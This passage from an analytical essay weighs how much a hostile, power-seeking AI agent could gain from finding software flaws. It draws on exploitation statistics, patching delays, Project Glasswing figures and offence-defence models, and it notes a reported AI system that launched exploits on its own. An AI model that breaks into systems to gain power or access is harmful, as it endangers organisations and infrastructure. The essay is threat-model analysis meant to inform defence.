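Rapid7, another security firm, measures the time to exploitation from public disclosure, which better shows how quickly attackers start using published flaws. In the third quarter of 2026, 71% of the exploitation it tracked began within a week of disclosure (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). High-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average (Townsend, 2026, *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*).

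Attacks can continue after a fix comes out, and more attackers may join in. In 2025 at least two groups exploited a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for sharing documents within an organisation, before Microsoft released patches in late July. Three more groups started exploiting the flaw afterwards.

An agent that could build an exploit within an hour of a flaw's disclosure would be about three days ahead of the attackers in Rapid7's data. It could break into many systems in that time. But if the owners take months to install the fix, other attackers can exploit those systems for nearly as long as the agent can.

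### One flaw in 431

The number of publicly disclosed flaws is growing much faster than the number that attackers exploit. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports figures from Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Disclosures rose from 5,045 CVEs in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Over those eight months, Google saw attackers exploit 141 flaws, compared with 127 in all of 2025.

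That is 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, or one in 431, which implies about 60,800 disclosures over the eight months:

141 / 60,800 ≈ 0.0023

The share of flaws that attackers will ever use is probably higher, because they had only a few weeks to use those disclosed in August and Google can count only detected attacks. But even if the true share were ten times as high, attackers would still be ignoring almost 98% of disclosed flaws. Microsoft's *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* (Tsarfaty and Begam, 2026) also finds that attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset of flaws.

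The number of flaws is a poor guide to an attacker's opportunities. If an agent found 10,000 new flaws resembling those in the public catalogue, today's attackers would use about 23 of them, though an agent better at building exploits might use more. Attacks are still not rare, because attackers can use one flaw against thousands of organisations.

AI-discovered flaws seem somewhat more useful to attackers than others. Google found that half of the flaws it thought AI had discovered would let an outsider run programs on the victim's machine, compared with 26% of other flaws. It rated 58% of the AI-discovered flaws medium risk and 39% low, compared with 28% and 69% of other flaws. Google attributes this to people pointing AI tools at important software to begin with. CVE entries also have no standard label for AI discoveries, so Google may be missing many of the less notable ones.

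An AI research agent from the firm Hacktron found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was exploiting it within four days of its disclosure, and five more groups were doing so within seven days.

Most AI-discovered flaws, however, have no known attacks. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) takes the estimate in its title from VulnCheck, a firm that tracks which flaws attackers use. VulnCheck later examined 442 CVEs that credit Anthropic and found that attackers had used two. Google's overall rate would give about one, so the difference is too small to show whether these flaws are more or less attractive to attackers than average.

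### What changed in 2026

Attackers exploited about 10.6 flaws a month in 2025 and 17.6 a month in the first eight months of 2026. Flaws that Google rates high-risk account for the entire increase. Google gives a flaw this rating if attackers could use it reliably and widely without having to get past any major obstacle. It counted 28 exploited high-risk flaws in 2025 (2.3 a month) and 75 in the first eight months of 2026 (9.4 a month). The rate for all other exploited flaws was 8.25 a month in both periods.

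Google attributes the increase to the fast use of these high-risk flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days" (quoted in Greig, 2026, *Google*). The figures support the claim about zero-days less clearly. Zero-days rose from about 8 a month to 11, and subtracting them from the totals leaves about 2.6 n-days a month in 2025 and 6.6 in 2026. N-days grew much faster, but zero-days contributed more than 40% of the increase, assuming Google counted both in the same way.

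Charrier and colleagues counted 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025, and thought the yearly number was settling between 60 and 100. Eleven a month would make 132 for 2026, well above that range.

Google suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and announcements than to have it discover new flaws. In November it reported finding an AI system that wrote and launched exploits for already patched flaws with no human involved (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). Such attacks do not yet seem to be common. Townsend reports that Rapid7 saw AI used in only 8% of the incidents it tracked in the third quarter of 2026, though investigators may often fail to recognise it.

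### Finding has outrun fixing

Defenders have been using AI to find flaws on a much larger scale. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, giving about 50 partners access to Mythos Preview to search their own software. Anthropic also searched open-source projects itself. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that outsiders can measure only the open-source part, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco can patch their own products quietly.

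Anthropic's figures track the open-source flaws from when a model first flags them as possible flaws to when a fix is released. The May column combines the project's first update with a copy of its public dashboard saved by Openwall (2026), and the November column comes from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026).

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
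| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

The rows cover different sets of flaws, so not every flaw passes through them in order. In May, the 1,752 flaws that reviewers had examined came from the 6,202 that the model rated high or critical, while the counts of reports and patches cover every level of severity. Anthropic also sends many reports to maintainers without outside review, sometimes at their request. By November, 3,225 of the 5,087 reports had gone out this way, so some of those may be false alarms.

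By May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws and knew of patches for 75 of them, or 14%. It had confirmed another 827 but not yet reported them.

Maintainers had patched 6% of reported flaws by May and 12% by November. But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Between the two dates, Anthropic's total of reported flaws grew by about 21 a day, while maintainers patched about three a day. At that pace, they would need nearly four years to clear the backlog, even if nobody reported anything new.

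Anthropic gave three reasons in May for the small number of patches. Maintainers normally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time had not passed. Some projects release fixes without announcing them, so Anthropic had probably missed a few. Many maintainers also had more reports than they could handle, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

By November, the 90 days had long passed for the 1,596 flaws reported in May. Even if all 629 patches had gone to those flaws, 967 would still have been open after more than five months. The true number could be lower, because Anthropic has since removed duplicates and may still not know of some patches. It could also be higher, because many of the patches must have gone to newer reports. Either way, the early date of the first update does not explain most of the delay.

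Anthropic also says that a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. This is compatible with the backlog if the average covers only the flaws that maintainers have patched.

Several people have doubted the figures. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy" about the data, and objected that Anthropic would not release the details. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) called the results in November a "staggering failure", comparing 217 fixes with 37,966 findings. But the 217 are only the flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public list of 7,349 individual findings. The dashboard showed 629 fixes in total on the same date. KIberblick compared the two sets of numbers and concluded that part of VulnCheck's criticism rests on a misreading.

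The list also includes about 1,650 duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines this kind of duplicate as two of Anthropic's own findings that turn out to be the same flaw. The duplicates therefore don't show how often other people find the same flaws, although VulnCheck takes them as a sign that others are doing so while Anthropic's reports wait.

VulnCheck has a stronger case when it complains that direct reports shift the work of checking onto maintainers. People are the bottleneck at each stage. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says a shortage of people to check the findings still limits the company. In November, nearly 31,600 candidate vulnerabilities were waiting for review. Reviewers had confirmed 94% of those they examined, but they start with the ones that look most serious, so the rate for the rest could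 be quite different.

Companies that repair their own code can fix flaws much faster than open-source projects. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for business customers, those customers used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says open-source fixes are slower because they usually depend on volunteers and a private exchange of reports. Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and from January 2027 it plans to shorten the disclosure period for serious open-source flaws to 30 days (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues*, 2026). A shorter deadline may hurry maintainers along, but if they cannot work any faster, more flaws could become public before a fix exists.

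This evidence makes the priority claim stronger than it appeared from the collision studies. Defenders with a strong model may well find the flaws that a hostile agent would have used, but those flaws then stay open for several months, and possibly years. In that time, an agent with a similarly strong model could probably find many of them too.

### Installing the fix

A patch doesn't protect a system until someone installs it. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* has some of the best data on how quickly organisations install patches. The data runs from November 2024 to October 2025, before Mythos Preview existed, and covers the flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities, which organisations have the most reason to fix.

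The 13,000 organisations in the sample had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws examined, down from 38% the year before, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). The median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43. This median presumably covers only the flaws that organisations finished fixing, since most remained at least partly open.

The organisations may not have been working any less. Tenable, a security firm that supplied some of Verizon's data, reports in *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) that they had nearly 50% more of these flaws to deal with than a year earlier. Fixing 38% of 100 flaws means 38 repairs, and fixing 26% of 150 means 39. On these rough figures, organisations made about as many repairs as before, but attackers had given them more flaws to fix.

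If that is what happened, the share of flaws repaired will fall in 2026. Google's monthly count of exploited flaws rose by about two-thirds between 2025 and 2026. The same rise in CISA's catalogue would increase the 150 flaws to 250, and 39 repairs would then cover only 16% of them.

The credit-rating firm Moody's found that flaws attackers were known to be using took a median of 87 days to patch, about twice Verizon's figure (Poireault, 2026, *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds*). The two studies may differ in the kinds of organisation they covered or in when they counted a flaw as fixed. In data from the firm Detectify on 1,293 companies, 86% to 97% of the serious flaws still open were more than 90 days old (Zorz, 2026, *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old*).

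Detectify's percentages make companies look slower to fix flaws than they are, because a flaw that stays open for years keeps being counted, while one fixed within a week soon drops out. Suppose a company learns of ten serious flaws a month, fixes nine within a week and never fixes the tenth. After four years it will have about 50 open flaws, and 45 of them, or 90%, will be more than 90 days old, even though the company fixes 90% of its flaws promptly. But those 45 flaws matter more to an attacker than how quickly the company fixed the others.

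### Organisations and machines that fall behind

Some organisations are much easier to break into than the medians suggest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge" organisations. They depend on old software, have too few security staff and are slow to install patches. The paper cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given their staff any security training in the past year. The share that actually installs updates within two weeks may be even lower, since some businesses may not follow their policy.

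Murphy and Stone think that many of these organisations have escaped serious attacks because skilled attackers are scarce. Breaking into a network takes hours of expert work, and there are far more vulnerable companies than experts willing to commit the crime. If a break-in costs $10,000 in skilled labour and the attacker expects to make $4,000 from it, the company is safe however bad its defences are, and its managers can reasonably decide to spend their money elsewhere. If AI cuts the cost to $1,000 and nothing at the company changes, the same break-in earns a $3,000 profit.

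The figures on attacks and repairs fit this account. Attackers use a tiny share of the available flaws, and organisations do not fully fix most of even those, so attackers are evidently not short of ways in. The evidence that AI has already changed the economics is weaker. Mandiant does not consider 2025 a year in which break-ins resulted directly from AI, and Rapid7's 8% suggests a modest role in 2026. If the predicted change does come, an AI about as good as a human expert and much cheaper would be enough to cause it, so the advantage would be in speed rather than superior cognition.

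Industrial sites such as power stations and water works probably patch more slowly than the companies in Verizon's and Moody's data. An operator may have to stop a plant to install an update, and has to be sure that the machinery will still work afterwards. Industrial equipment also tends to stay in service much longer than office computers.

Some products no longer get patches because the maker has stopped supporting them or gone out of business. Any flaw people find after that stays open until someone replaces the machine. If they find two a year in a controller that stays in use for ten years after support ends, it will end up with 20 open flaws that any attacker can read about. The operator can still keep the controller off the internet or restrict who can reach it, so attackers can't always exploit an open flaw.

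Routers and the devices that let staff connect remotely often cannot run the security software that monitors ordinary computers. Kutscher describes espionage groups that target these devices for this reason. On some of them, the groups installed software that survived repairs and restarts. An attacker may therefore keep control of a device that its owners cannot easily inspect, even after they install the patch. Flaws in such equipment and other security appliances made up 14% of those exploited in the first eight months of 2026, according to Greig.

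### Ways in that need no flaw

Attackers often get in without exploiting a software flaw. Mandiant traced 32% of the intrusions it investigated in 2025 to exploits. Another 6% began with deceptive emails and 11% with voice phishing, in which a caller talks an employee into giving up a password or approving access. In 10%, the attackers used access that somebody had gained in an earlier break-in, which may itself have started with an exploit.

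Verizon's data show almost the same share for exploits, 31%. Stolen or misused passwords accounted for 13%, according to Information Security Buzz. Software flaws overtook passwords as the most common way in for the first time in the 19 years of Verizon's report. This happened before AI tools began finding flaws in large numbers, and Verizon blames slow patching.

Roughly two-thirds of break-ins in each dataset therefore started some other way, or in a way investigators could not establish. Both samples are biased, because Mandiant sees the victims who hire it and Verizon depends on what its partners report. Both datasets still show that attackers would have many other ways to break in even if software had no flaws. In 2025, for example, one group called the help desk and impersonated employees who needed a new password.

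This makes flaws less necessary for an agent that wants to get into a particular organisation. It also makes an exceptional ability to find them less valuable, because any competent criminal can try the same phone call.

### How much a secret flaw adds

How much an attacker gains from a secret flaw depends on how well the targets deal with known ones. Suppose an attacker wants to enter 1,000 organisations and can already enter 700 of them through an old flaw or a stolen password. It then finds a secret flaw in a product that 40% of the organisations use. If well-defended organisations are as likely to use the product as the others, the flaw gives access to 400 organisations, but the attacker could already enter 280 of those. The secret flaw therefore raises the number it can enter from 700 to 820, an increase of 17%.

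These numbers are invented, but with any similar proportions the secret flaw adds fairly little to the total. The 120 new victims, however, are the organisations that patch promptly and protect their passwords, and they probably include many of the banks, armed forces and technology companies that an agent seeking power would most want to enter.

At a well-run organisation, an attacker also gains much more time from keeping a flaw secret than from exploiting a public one quickly. A public flaw is usable until the organisation installs the fix, which takes a median of 43 days in Verizon's data and perhaps a few days at the best-defended companies. Being three days faster than other attackers lengthens a 43-day opportunity by less than a tenth. In the RAND study, secret flaws took an average of 6.9 years to become public. AI tools were not yet searching the same code at that time, so a secret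 flaw may not last nearly as long now, but it would probably still outlast a public flaw at a company that patches within days.

In 2025, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spying tools to governments, than to governments' own espionage groups. These vendors mainly attack phones and browsers, whose makers have steadily made simple attacks harder. Chinese espionage groups used at least ten zero-days, often against network equipment.

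Criminals looking for money used only nine zero-days, and Charrier and colleagues connect two of those to ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. Yet Verizon found ransomware in 48% of all breaches. Ransomware gangs may also have used some of the zero-days that Google could not attribute to anyone, but most gangs evidently operate without zero-days.

Criminals do gain a lot from a secret flaw when it is in a product that many companies expose to the internet. The three flaws Mandiant saw most often in its 2025 investigations were all zero-days of this kind. One was in Oracle's E-Business Suite, which companies use to run their finances and other operations. Attackers were using it by 9 August, weeks before a patch existed, so the victims could not have prevented the attacks by patching faster. In late September the attackers sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations.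 An attacker with a secret flaw can reach many organisations before any of them has a fix and before a public announcement brings in other attackers.

An agent that wanted money or stolen computing power could get much of what it wanted using publicly known flaws and stolen passwords, though many criminals would be doing the same. It would need secret flaws to break into a careful military or a rival AI company, or to surprise many well-run organisations at once. The slow repair of known flaws makes attacks easier for everyone, but gives one very capable agent little advantage over the rest.

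## If both sides grow more capable, who gains?

An agent that is very good at finding flaws will probably face defenders who also have better tools. They search much of the same code, sometimes with the same models. Analysts compare the two sides using the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to succeed relative to what the defender spends. If it takes $3 million to beat defences that cost $1 million, the balance is three to one.

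Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that quoting a single spending ratio, such as 3 to 1, assumes that $6 million is just enough to beat $2 million. They argue that the ratio often changes as both sides spend more, first in the attacker's favour and later in the defender's. For example, an attacker can go around a half-built border wall, so the money that finishes the wall does far more good than the money that started it.

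### Counting the flaws that are left

Suppose a program contains *N* flaws. The attacker finds each one with probability *a*, and the defender finds and fixes each one with probability *d*. The attacker can use a flaw only by finding one that the defender missed. If the two searches are independent, the chance of that is *a* × (1 − *d*) for each flaw, so the expected number left to the attacker is:

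*N* · *a* · (1 − *d*)

Garfinkel and Dafoe derive the same formula in other symbols, without fitting it to data. For a program with 1,000 flaws and two equally good searchers, it gives:

| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attacker finds | Defender has fixed, out of those | Left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 900 | 810 | 90 |

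Although the two sides are equally skilled in every row, the attacker does best when both are moderately good at finding flaws. When both search badly, they find few flaws and mostly different ones, so the attacker can use nearly everything it finds. As both improve, they find more of the same flaws, and the defender has already fixed most of what the attacker finds.

Suppose the attacker is superior, with *a* = 0.99 against the defender's *d* = 0.9. It misses only ten flaws in the whole program, while the defender misses 100. But the attacker has only 99 usable flaws, nine more than it would have if it were the defender's equal. If the defender also improves to 0.99, the attacker's total drops to about ten. Even a perfect attacker facing the 0.9 defender could have no more than 100, because the defender has fixed the other 900.

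The defender's coverage does not always matter this much. If both sides start at 0.1, an attacker who improves to 0.2 doubles its total from 90 to 180, while a defender who improves to 0.2 reduces the attacker's total from 90 to 80. Each extra percentage point of attacker skill adds *N*(1 − *d*)/100 flaws to that total, and each extra point of defender skill removes *Na*/100. A small improvement therefore helps the attacker more when *a* + *d* is less than one, and the defender more when it is greater than one.

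Defenders benefit from the later stage only if they can find nearly all the flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence ever reaches that stage. If each interceptor has a 50% chance of hitting its target, ten interceptors fired at ten missiles let five through on average, and a hundred fired at a hundred let fifty through. When both sides spend more, only the attacker gains, because the defender cannot deploy enough interceptors to make up for the misses. Software would be similar if it had so many flaws that no practical search could find most of them.

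### When both sides find the same flaws

The formula assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If each side has a 0.5 chance of finding each flaw, the attacker is left with no flaws when both sides always find the same ones, and 500 when they always find different ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that more overlap helps the defender, and suggest that automated tools might produce more overlap than human searchers do. The duplicate reports that software maintainers received in 2026 fit that suggestion.

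Overlap also changes how much the attacker gains from its lead. If the superior attacker finds everything the defender finds, plus some more, it is left with *N*(*a* − *d*) usable flaws. That number depends only on the size of the lead, and it is zero when the two sides are equal. An attacker at 0.99 facing a defender at 0.9 has 90 usable flaws, and so does an attacker at 0.59 facing a defender at 0.5.

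So the result that coverage matters more than the lead depends partly on assuming independence. The evidence from AI models falls between the two cases. Weaker models often find the same flaws as stronger ones, but on ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 exploited 26 flaws that the stronger Mythos Preview did not.

However the findings overlap, the attacker can never be left with more usable flaws than the defender missed. This limits how much an attacker can gain from being able to find flaws the defender can't. If a program has 1,000 flaws and 5% of them are beyond any tool the defender can get, an agent that can find those keeps up to 50 flaws, however much the defender spends.

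### When developers keep adding flaws

The formula also describes a single search of a program that never changes. Suppose instead that developers add ten flaws a month, and that each side takes an average of 20 months to find any given flaw, with the same chance of finding it every month. The attacker gets there first half the time and then keeps the flaw for another 20 months on average. At any moment it holds:

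10 × ½ × 20 = 100 flaws

If both sides become twice as fast, the attacker still finds half the flaws first but keeps each one for only ten months, so it holds 50 flaws. In this version, equal progress helps the defender from the start. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, the attacker gains at first because there is a backlog of old flaws that neither side has searched for properly. Firefox and curl turned out to have roughly this kind of backlog in 2026.

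A large lead in speed helps the attacker surprisingly little here. An attacker ten times faster than the defender would hold about 182 flaws instead of 100. If the defender were ten times faster, the attacker would hold about two.

These figures assume that developers keep adding flaws at the same rate. If AI makes both sides twice as fast but also doubles the number of new flaws, the attacker again holds 100. Murphy and Stone quote Lohn's (2025) forecast that AI will bring "a larger number of more complex products to defend". Lohn's paper, *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, reviews the arguments on each side. Safer programming languages or machine-checked proofs could instead reduce the number of new flaws.

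*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) proves a related result about attacks on AI systems. If the number of possible attacks is finite, each one always has some chance of being found, and repairs work and last, then defenders will eventually block them all. If the number keeps growing, defenders will eventually block any particular attack but may never have them all blocked at once. An attacker can use any flaw that is still open, so eventually blocking each attack offers little protection on any given day.

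Who gains also depends on how long a search keeps producing new flaws. In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) model the rate of discovery as falling during a search, using published measurements of how steeply it falls. In their model of basic fuzzing, the rate falls with the cube of time, so on the tenth day a fuzzer finds new flaws at a thousandth of its first-day rate. For a large group of people who pool their findings, the rate on the tenth day is still about 40% of the first-day rate.

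A fuzzer therefore soon finds nearly all the flaws it ever will. Making it faster helps defenders, who can fix those flaws before the software ships. People, however, keep finding more flaws, and under this curve their total has no limit. Lohn and Jackson conclude that tools that are only faster should improve security, while more creative tools "may actually hurt more than they help", because they keep finding flaws long after the software is in use.

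That is close to the distinction between speed and reach, and it suggests that reach is more dangerous for everyone, whichever side has it. But a real program has a finite number of flaws, so the human curve must eventually drop. Defenders with a creative tool could also use it before releasing their software. The conclusion holds best for software already in use and hard to update, which describes a lot of infrastructure.

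### When repairs are slow or break things

In the models so far, a flaw disappears as soon as the defender finds it. In reality, someone has to write a patch and the owners have to install it, which they often do slowly. Lohn and Jackson also modelled this race, and theirs is the only one of these formal models fitted to measured delays. In their data, about 80% of flaws had a patch by the day they became public, and half had an exploit within 50 days. After 100 days, about half of all machines had patches for half of the flaws.

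In the model, if attackers could write exploits instantly, 60% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than under the measured delays, at least for flaws where the defenders had no head start. If defenders could also write patches instantly, exposure would still be 30% higher than under the measured delays. Equal progress in writing code favours the attacker in this model because owners install the patches no faster than before. Making installation five times faster would cut peak exposure by about 25%, roughly twice the benefit of writing patches instantly.

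The installation data come from a 2015 study, and Lohn and Jackson note that installation has been getting faster, so the percentages are now only rough. The reason for the result still holds. Owners have to check that a patch won't break their systems, and AI that writes patches faster doesn't do that checking for them.

An experiment from October 2025 shows how much this need to keep systems running can handicap a defender. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches of 15 minutes each between two teams of AI agents, all using Claude Sonnet 4. Each team had to defend a vulnerable machine while attacking the other team's identical one.

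| Outcome | Share of 46 team entries |
|---|---|
| Attacker broke in | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 54.3% |
| Defender patched and kept every service running | 23.9% |
| Defender patched, kept every service running and let nobody in | 15.2% |

The defenders patched flaws at almost twice the rate that the attackers broke in, but this advantage disappears if the defenders must also keep their services running. Of the 25 entries that patched something, only 11 met this stricter standard. The defending agents often changed settings that had nothing to do with the flaw, and some of these changes took services down.

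The attackers did not gain a clear edge either, because the differences between 28.3% and the two stricter defence rates could easily be due to chance. But with so few matches, a real advantage for either side could have gone unnoticed. Fifteen minutes also left little time for a multi-stage attack, and people sometimes had to guide the agents. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes the software the agents ran on, and the paper ends by urging defenders to adopt that software. Sonnet 4 is much weaker than the models of late 2026, and the newer models might break fewer things while patching.

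In the formula, *d* should be the chance that the defender finds a flaw and fixes it without doing unacceptable damage. Judging by this experiment, that could be less than half the chance of fixing the flaw with or without such damage.

### Doubling everything in two models

Two models from October 2026 give different answers about what happens when AI strengthens both sides equally. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) treats unpatched flaws as a queue. Each flaw draws attackers, who attract more attackers, until the defender finds the flaw and works through the queue to patch it. The average number of attacks per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows at a lower rate than both the rate at which the defender finds flaws and the defender's spare patching capacity.

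In the paper's example, the crowd of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, while defenders find flaws at a rate of 0.25 and have spare patching capacity of 0.20. The average flaw then suffers 34 attacks. When both sides double their abilities, the crowd's growth rate rises to 0.55, because attackers arrive twice as fast but leave no faster. Spare patching capacity rises to 1.20, but the discovery rate only doubles to 0.50. The crowd now grows faster than defenders can find flaws, and the average number of attacks has no upper limit. To prevent this, defenders would have to increase their abilities more than 2.2 times while attackers doubled theirs.

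The average is infinite because rare flaws stay open for a very long time while the crowd of attackers keeps growing exponentially, which no real crowd can do forever. In a second version of the model, attackers gradually lose interest and the average stays finite. Cosandal and colleagues chose the numbers in their example rather than estimating them from data. The model also concerns crowds, so little of it applies to a single agent that keeps the flaws it finds to itself. Its most useful lesson is that defenders who improve only one part of their work may move the bottleneck to another.

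Majumdar and Chavan's model gives a more hopeful answer. It is a Stackelberg game, in which one side commits to a plan and the other responds. The defender first decides how fast to find flaws and how fast to recover from break-ins. The attacker then decides whether searching is worth the cost. It gives up if:

(defender's finding rate) × (defender's recovery rate) ≥ (value of access × attacker's search skill) / (cost of searching)

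With the model's illustrative numbers, the left side is 1, the right side is 4, and the attacker breaks in 50% of the time. If both sides become twice as good at searching, the figure stays at 50%. If the defender also recovers twice as fast, it falls to 29%. So this model favours the defender when everything doubles, while the queueing model's example favours the attackers. Neither model is calibrated to data, so we can't tell from their disagreement which is closer to the truth. It does show that the answer depends on details such as whether attackers attract other attackers.

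Deterrence also works only on an attacker that weighs whether an attack is worth it. The attacker in the example gives up if the defender becomes twice as fast at both finding and recovering. If an agent valued access 100 times as much, the defender would have to become 20 times as fast at both. An agent that needed a particular system to gain lasting power might value access at least that much.

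### When one way in is enough

The formula counts all flaws equally, but most are of little use to attackers. Google's data for 2026 imply that attackers used about one in 431 disclosed flaws. If the superior attacker's 99 leftover flaws were typical of disclosed flaws, today's attackers would probably use none of them. But they might not be typical, because the defender may have missed them for being unusually subtle.

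On the other hand, an attacker may need only one good flaw. The chance of having at least one is:

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *d*))ᴺ

Suppose an organisation's systems contain 1,000 flaws, each of which would let an attacker in, and defenders find and fix each with probability 0.9. A weak attacker with a 0.1 chance of finding any given flaw can still expect to find ten unfixed flaws. A superior attacker with a 0.99 chance can expect to find 99, but both are almost certain to get in. To bring the superior attacker's chance of getting in below 10%, the defenders would need to fix about 99.99% of the flaws.

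Superior skill matters much more against a smaller target. If the systems contain only ten such flaws, the weak attacker has about a 10% chance of getting in and the superior attacker has about 65%. If an attacker must get through three separate layers of this kind, the chances fall to about 0.1% and 27%. A superior attacker therefore has its largest relative advantage over a weak one against the best-protected targets, even though it fails there more often.

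These calculations show how two familiar sayings can both be true. Lohn lists "attackers only need one success" among nine arguments for offence, and "attackers must penetrate all defenses" among nine for defence. He describes 44 likely effects of AI on these arguments but concludes that the subject has too many parts for a single answer about who gains. His review contains no model or measurements of its own.

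Cost is another reason an attacker may need to do less than a defender. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's basic model, each side finds flaws in proportion to its effort. They report that their pattern still holds if later flaws are harder to find, but the defender then has to spend more to reach the favourable stage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) warns that the best AI may become too expensive for defenders to use on all their systems. Suppose one unit of computing finds half the flaws in a program. A defender with ten programs needs ten units to find half the flaws in each, while an attacker targeting one program needs only one unit.

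### Attackers first, defenders later?

Heather Adkins, Gadi Evron and Bruce Schneier expect both sides to gain, but not necessarily at the same time. In their essay about autonomous hacking on Schneier on Security, they argue that the balance already favoured attackers and that AI could now tip it much further. An AI agent can be useful without beating the best human hackers overall, as long as it improves on them in speed, scale, scope or sophistication. Cheap agents could also give ordinary criminals skills that used to be rare, and attackers might look for new flaws during a break-in instead of having to prepare months ahead.

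The essay then describes four overlapping stages in which defenders might catch up. Security researchers first become more productive. Their tools then become a service that companies run continuously, which the essay calls VulnOps. Next, software makers make finding and fixing flaws part of how they write programs. Finally, organisations use AI to patch the software they run without waiting for its maker. The essay calls all of this speculation, and it implies the order of the stages more than it argues for it.

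Lohn and Jackson's results give a reason to expect that order. An attacker can use a better tool on the day it gets one. The first two defensive stages mostly find more flaws, and the third mainly protects software not yet written. Only the fourth speeds up the installation of patches, which is the slowest step in the race. The fourth stage is also the hardest to arrange, because a patch that the software's maker has not approved may be wrong or clash with other software, and it is unclear who would be liable for the damage.

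The events of 2026 partly fit this account. Attackers exploited more flaws per month than in 2025, and defenders found flaws much faster than they could fix them. But Anthropic gave selected defenders access to Mythos Preview before attackers could use it. Developers who control access to the best models can therefore give defenders a head start in finding flaws, though this head start does not make owners install patches sooner.

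The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* also predicts short-term gains for attackers and a long-term advantage for defenders, but for a different reason. It argues that attacks require creativity and deception, which AI models are bad at, while defence mostly requires fast, accurate detection. In the exploitation tests of 2026, models built complete exploits for well-defended software, which makes the claim about creativity hard to maintain. The tests didn't measure deception, so an AI intruder may still struggle to stay hidden inside a network.

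All these forecasts assume defenders will use the new tools. Murphy and Stone object that many organisations won't, or will do so only after a damaging attack. They cite a projection that the world would spend $213 billion on cyber defence in 2025, but the money is very unevenly spread. If an organisation's coverage stays at 0.1 while the attacker's skill rises from 0.1 to 0.99, the number of usable flaws rises from 90 to 891 and never falls.

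Murphy and Stone also quote Lohn's observation that the small organisations that can't afford adequate defence often include critical infrastructure providers. These organisations may not reach the later stage that favours defenders unless somebody else pays for their defence. But an attacker with a 0.1 chance of finding each flaw already has 90 flaws to choose from at such an organisation, so it hardly needs superior cognition to get in.

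## Can exploitable flaws be engineered away?

Defenders who search for flaws can fix only the ones they find, which leaves the rest to any attacker who searches better. Engineers can also try to build a system in which a certain kind of flaw cannot occur. If they succeed, no attacker, however intelligent, can find a flaw of that kind, because there are none.

The easiest device to protect is one that takes no outside input, such as a mechanical light switch, which nobody can break into with software. But most infrastructure has to accept payments, meter readings or commands, so its safety depends on what its programs do with them.

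### A proof about a list

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a specification, an exact statement of what it must always or never do, and having a computer check the proof. Suppose that a program adds up a list of *n* numbers. It counts positions from 0, so the last number is at position *n* − 1, and it follows three steps:

1. Start at position *i* = 0.
2. If *i* is less than *n*, read the number at position *i* and add it to the total. Otherwise stop.
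3. Increase *i* by 1 and go back to step 2.

The specification is that the program never reads outside the list. This matters because the memory just after the list may contain something secret.

In the proof, *i* is never negative because it starts at 0 and only goes up. The program reads a number only after checking that *i* is less than *n*, so it never reads beyond position *n* − 1. The proof covers lists of any length, whereas a tester could try only some lists.

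The claim that *i* only goes up has a gap. Computers store numbers in a limited space, and a counter that passes its maximum can jump back to a negative number. The proof must also show that this can't happen here, because the program adds 1 only when *i* is less than *n*, so the result is at most *n*, which the computer can store. A proof checker, a program that tests whether each step follows, would reject the proof until someone filled this gap. If the programmer had mistakenly written "less than or equal to *n*", no valid proof would exist, because the program would read one position too far.

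Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that the strictness of proof checkers makes writing proofs an ideal job for language models. Any nonsense a model writes does no harm, because the checker rejects it and the model tries again.

### What a proof leaves out

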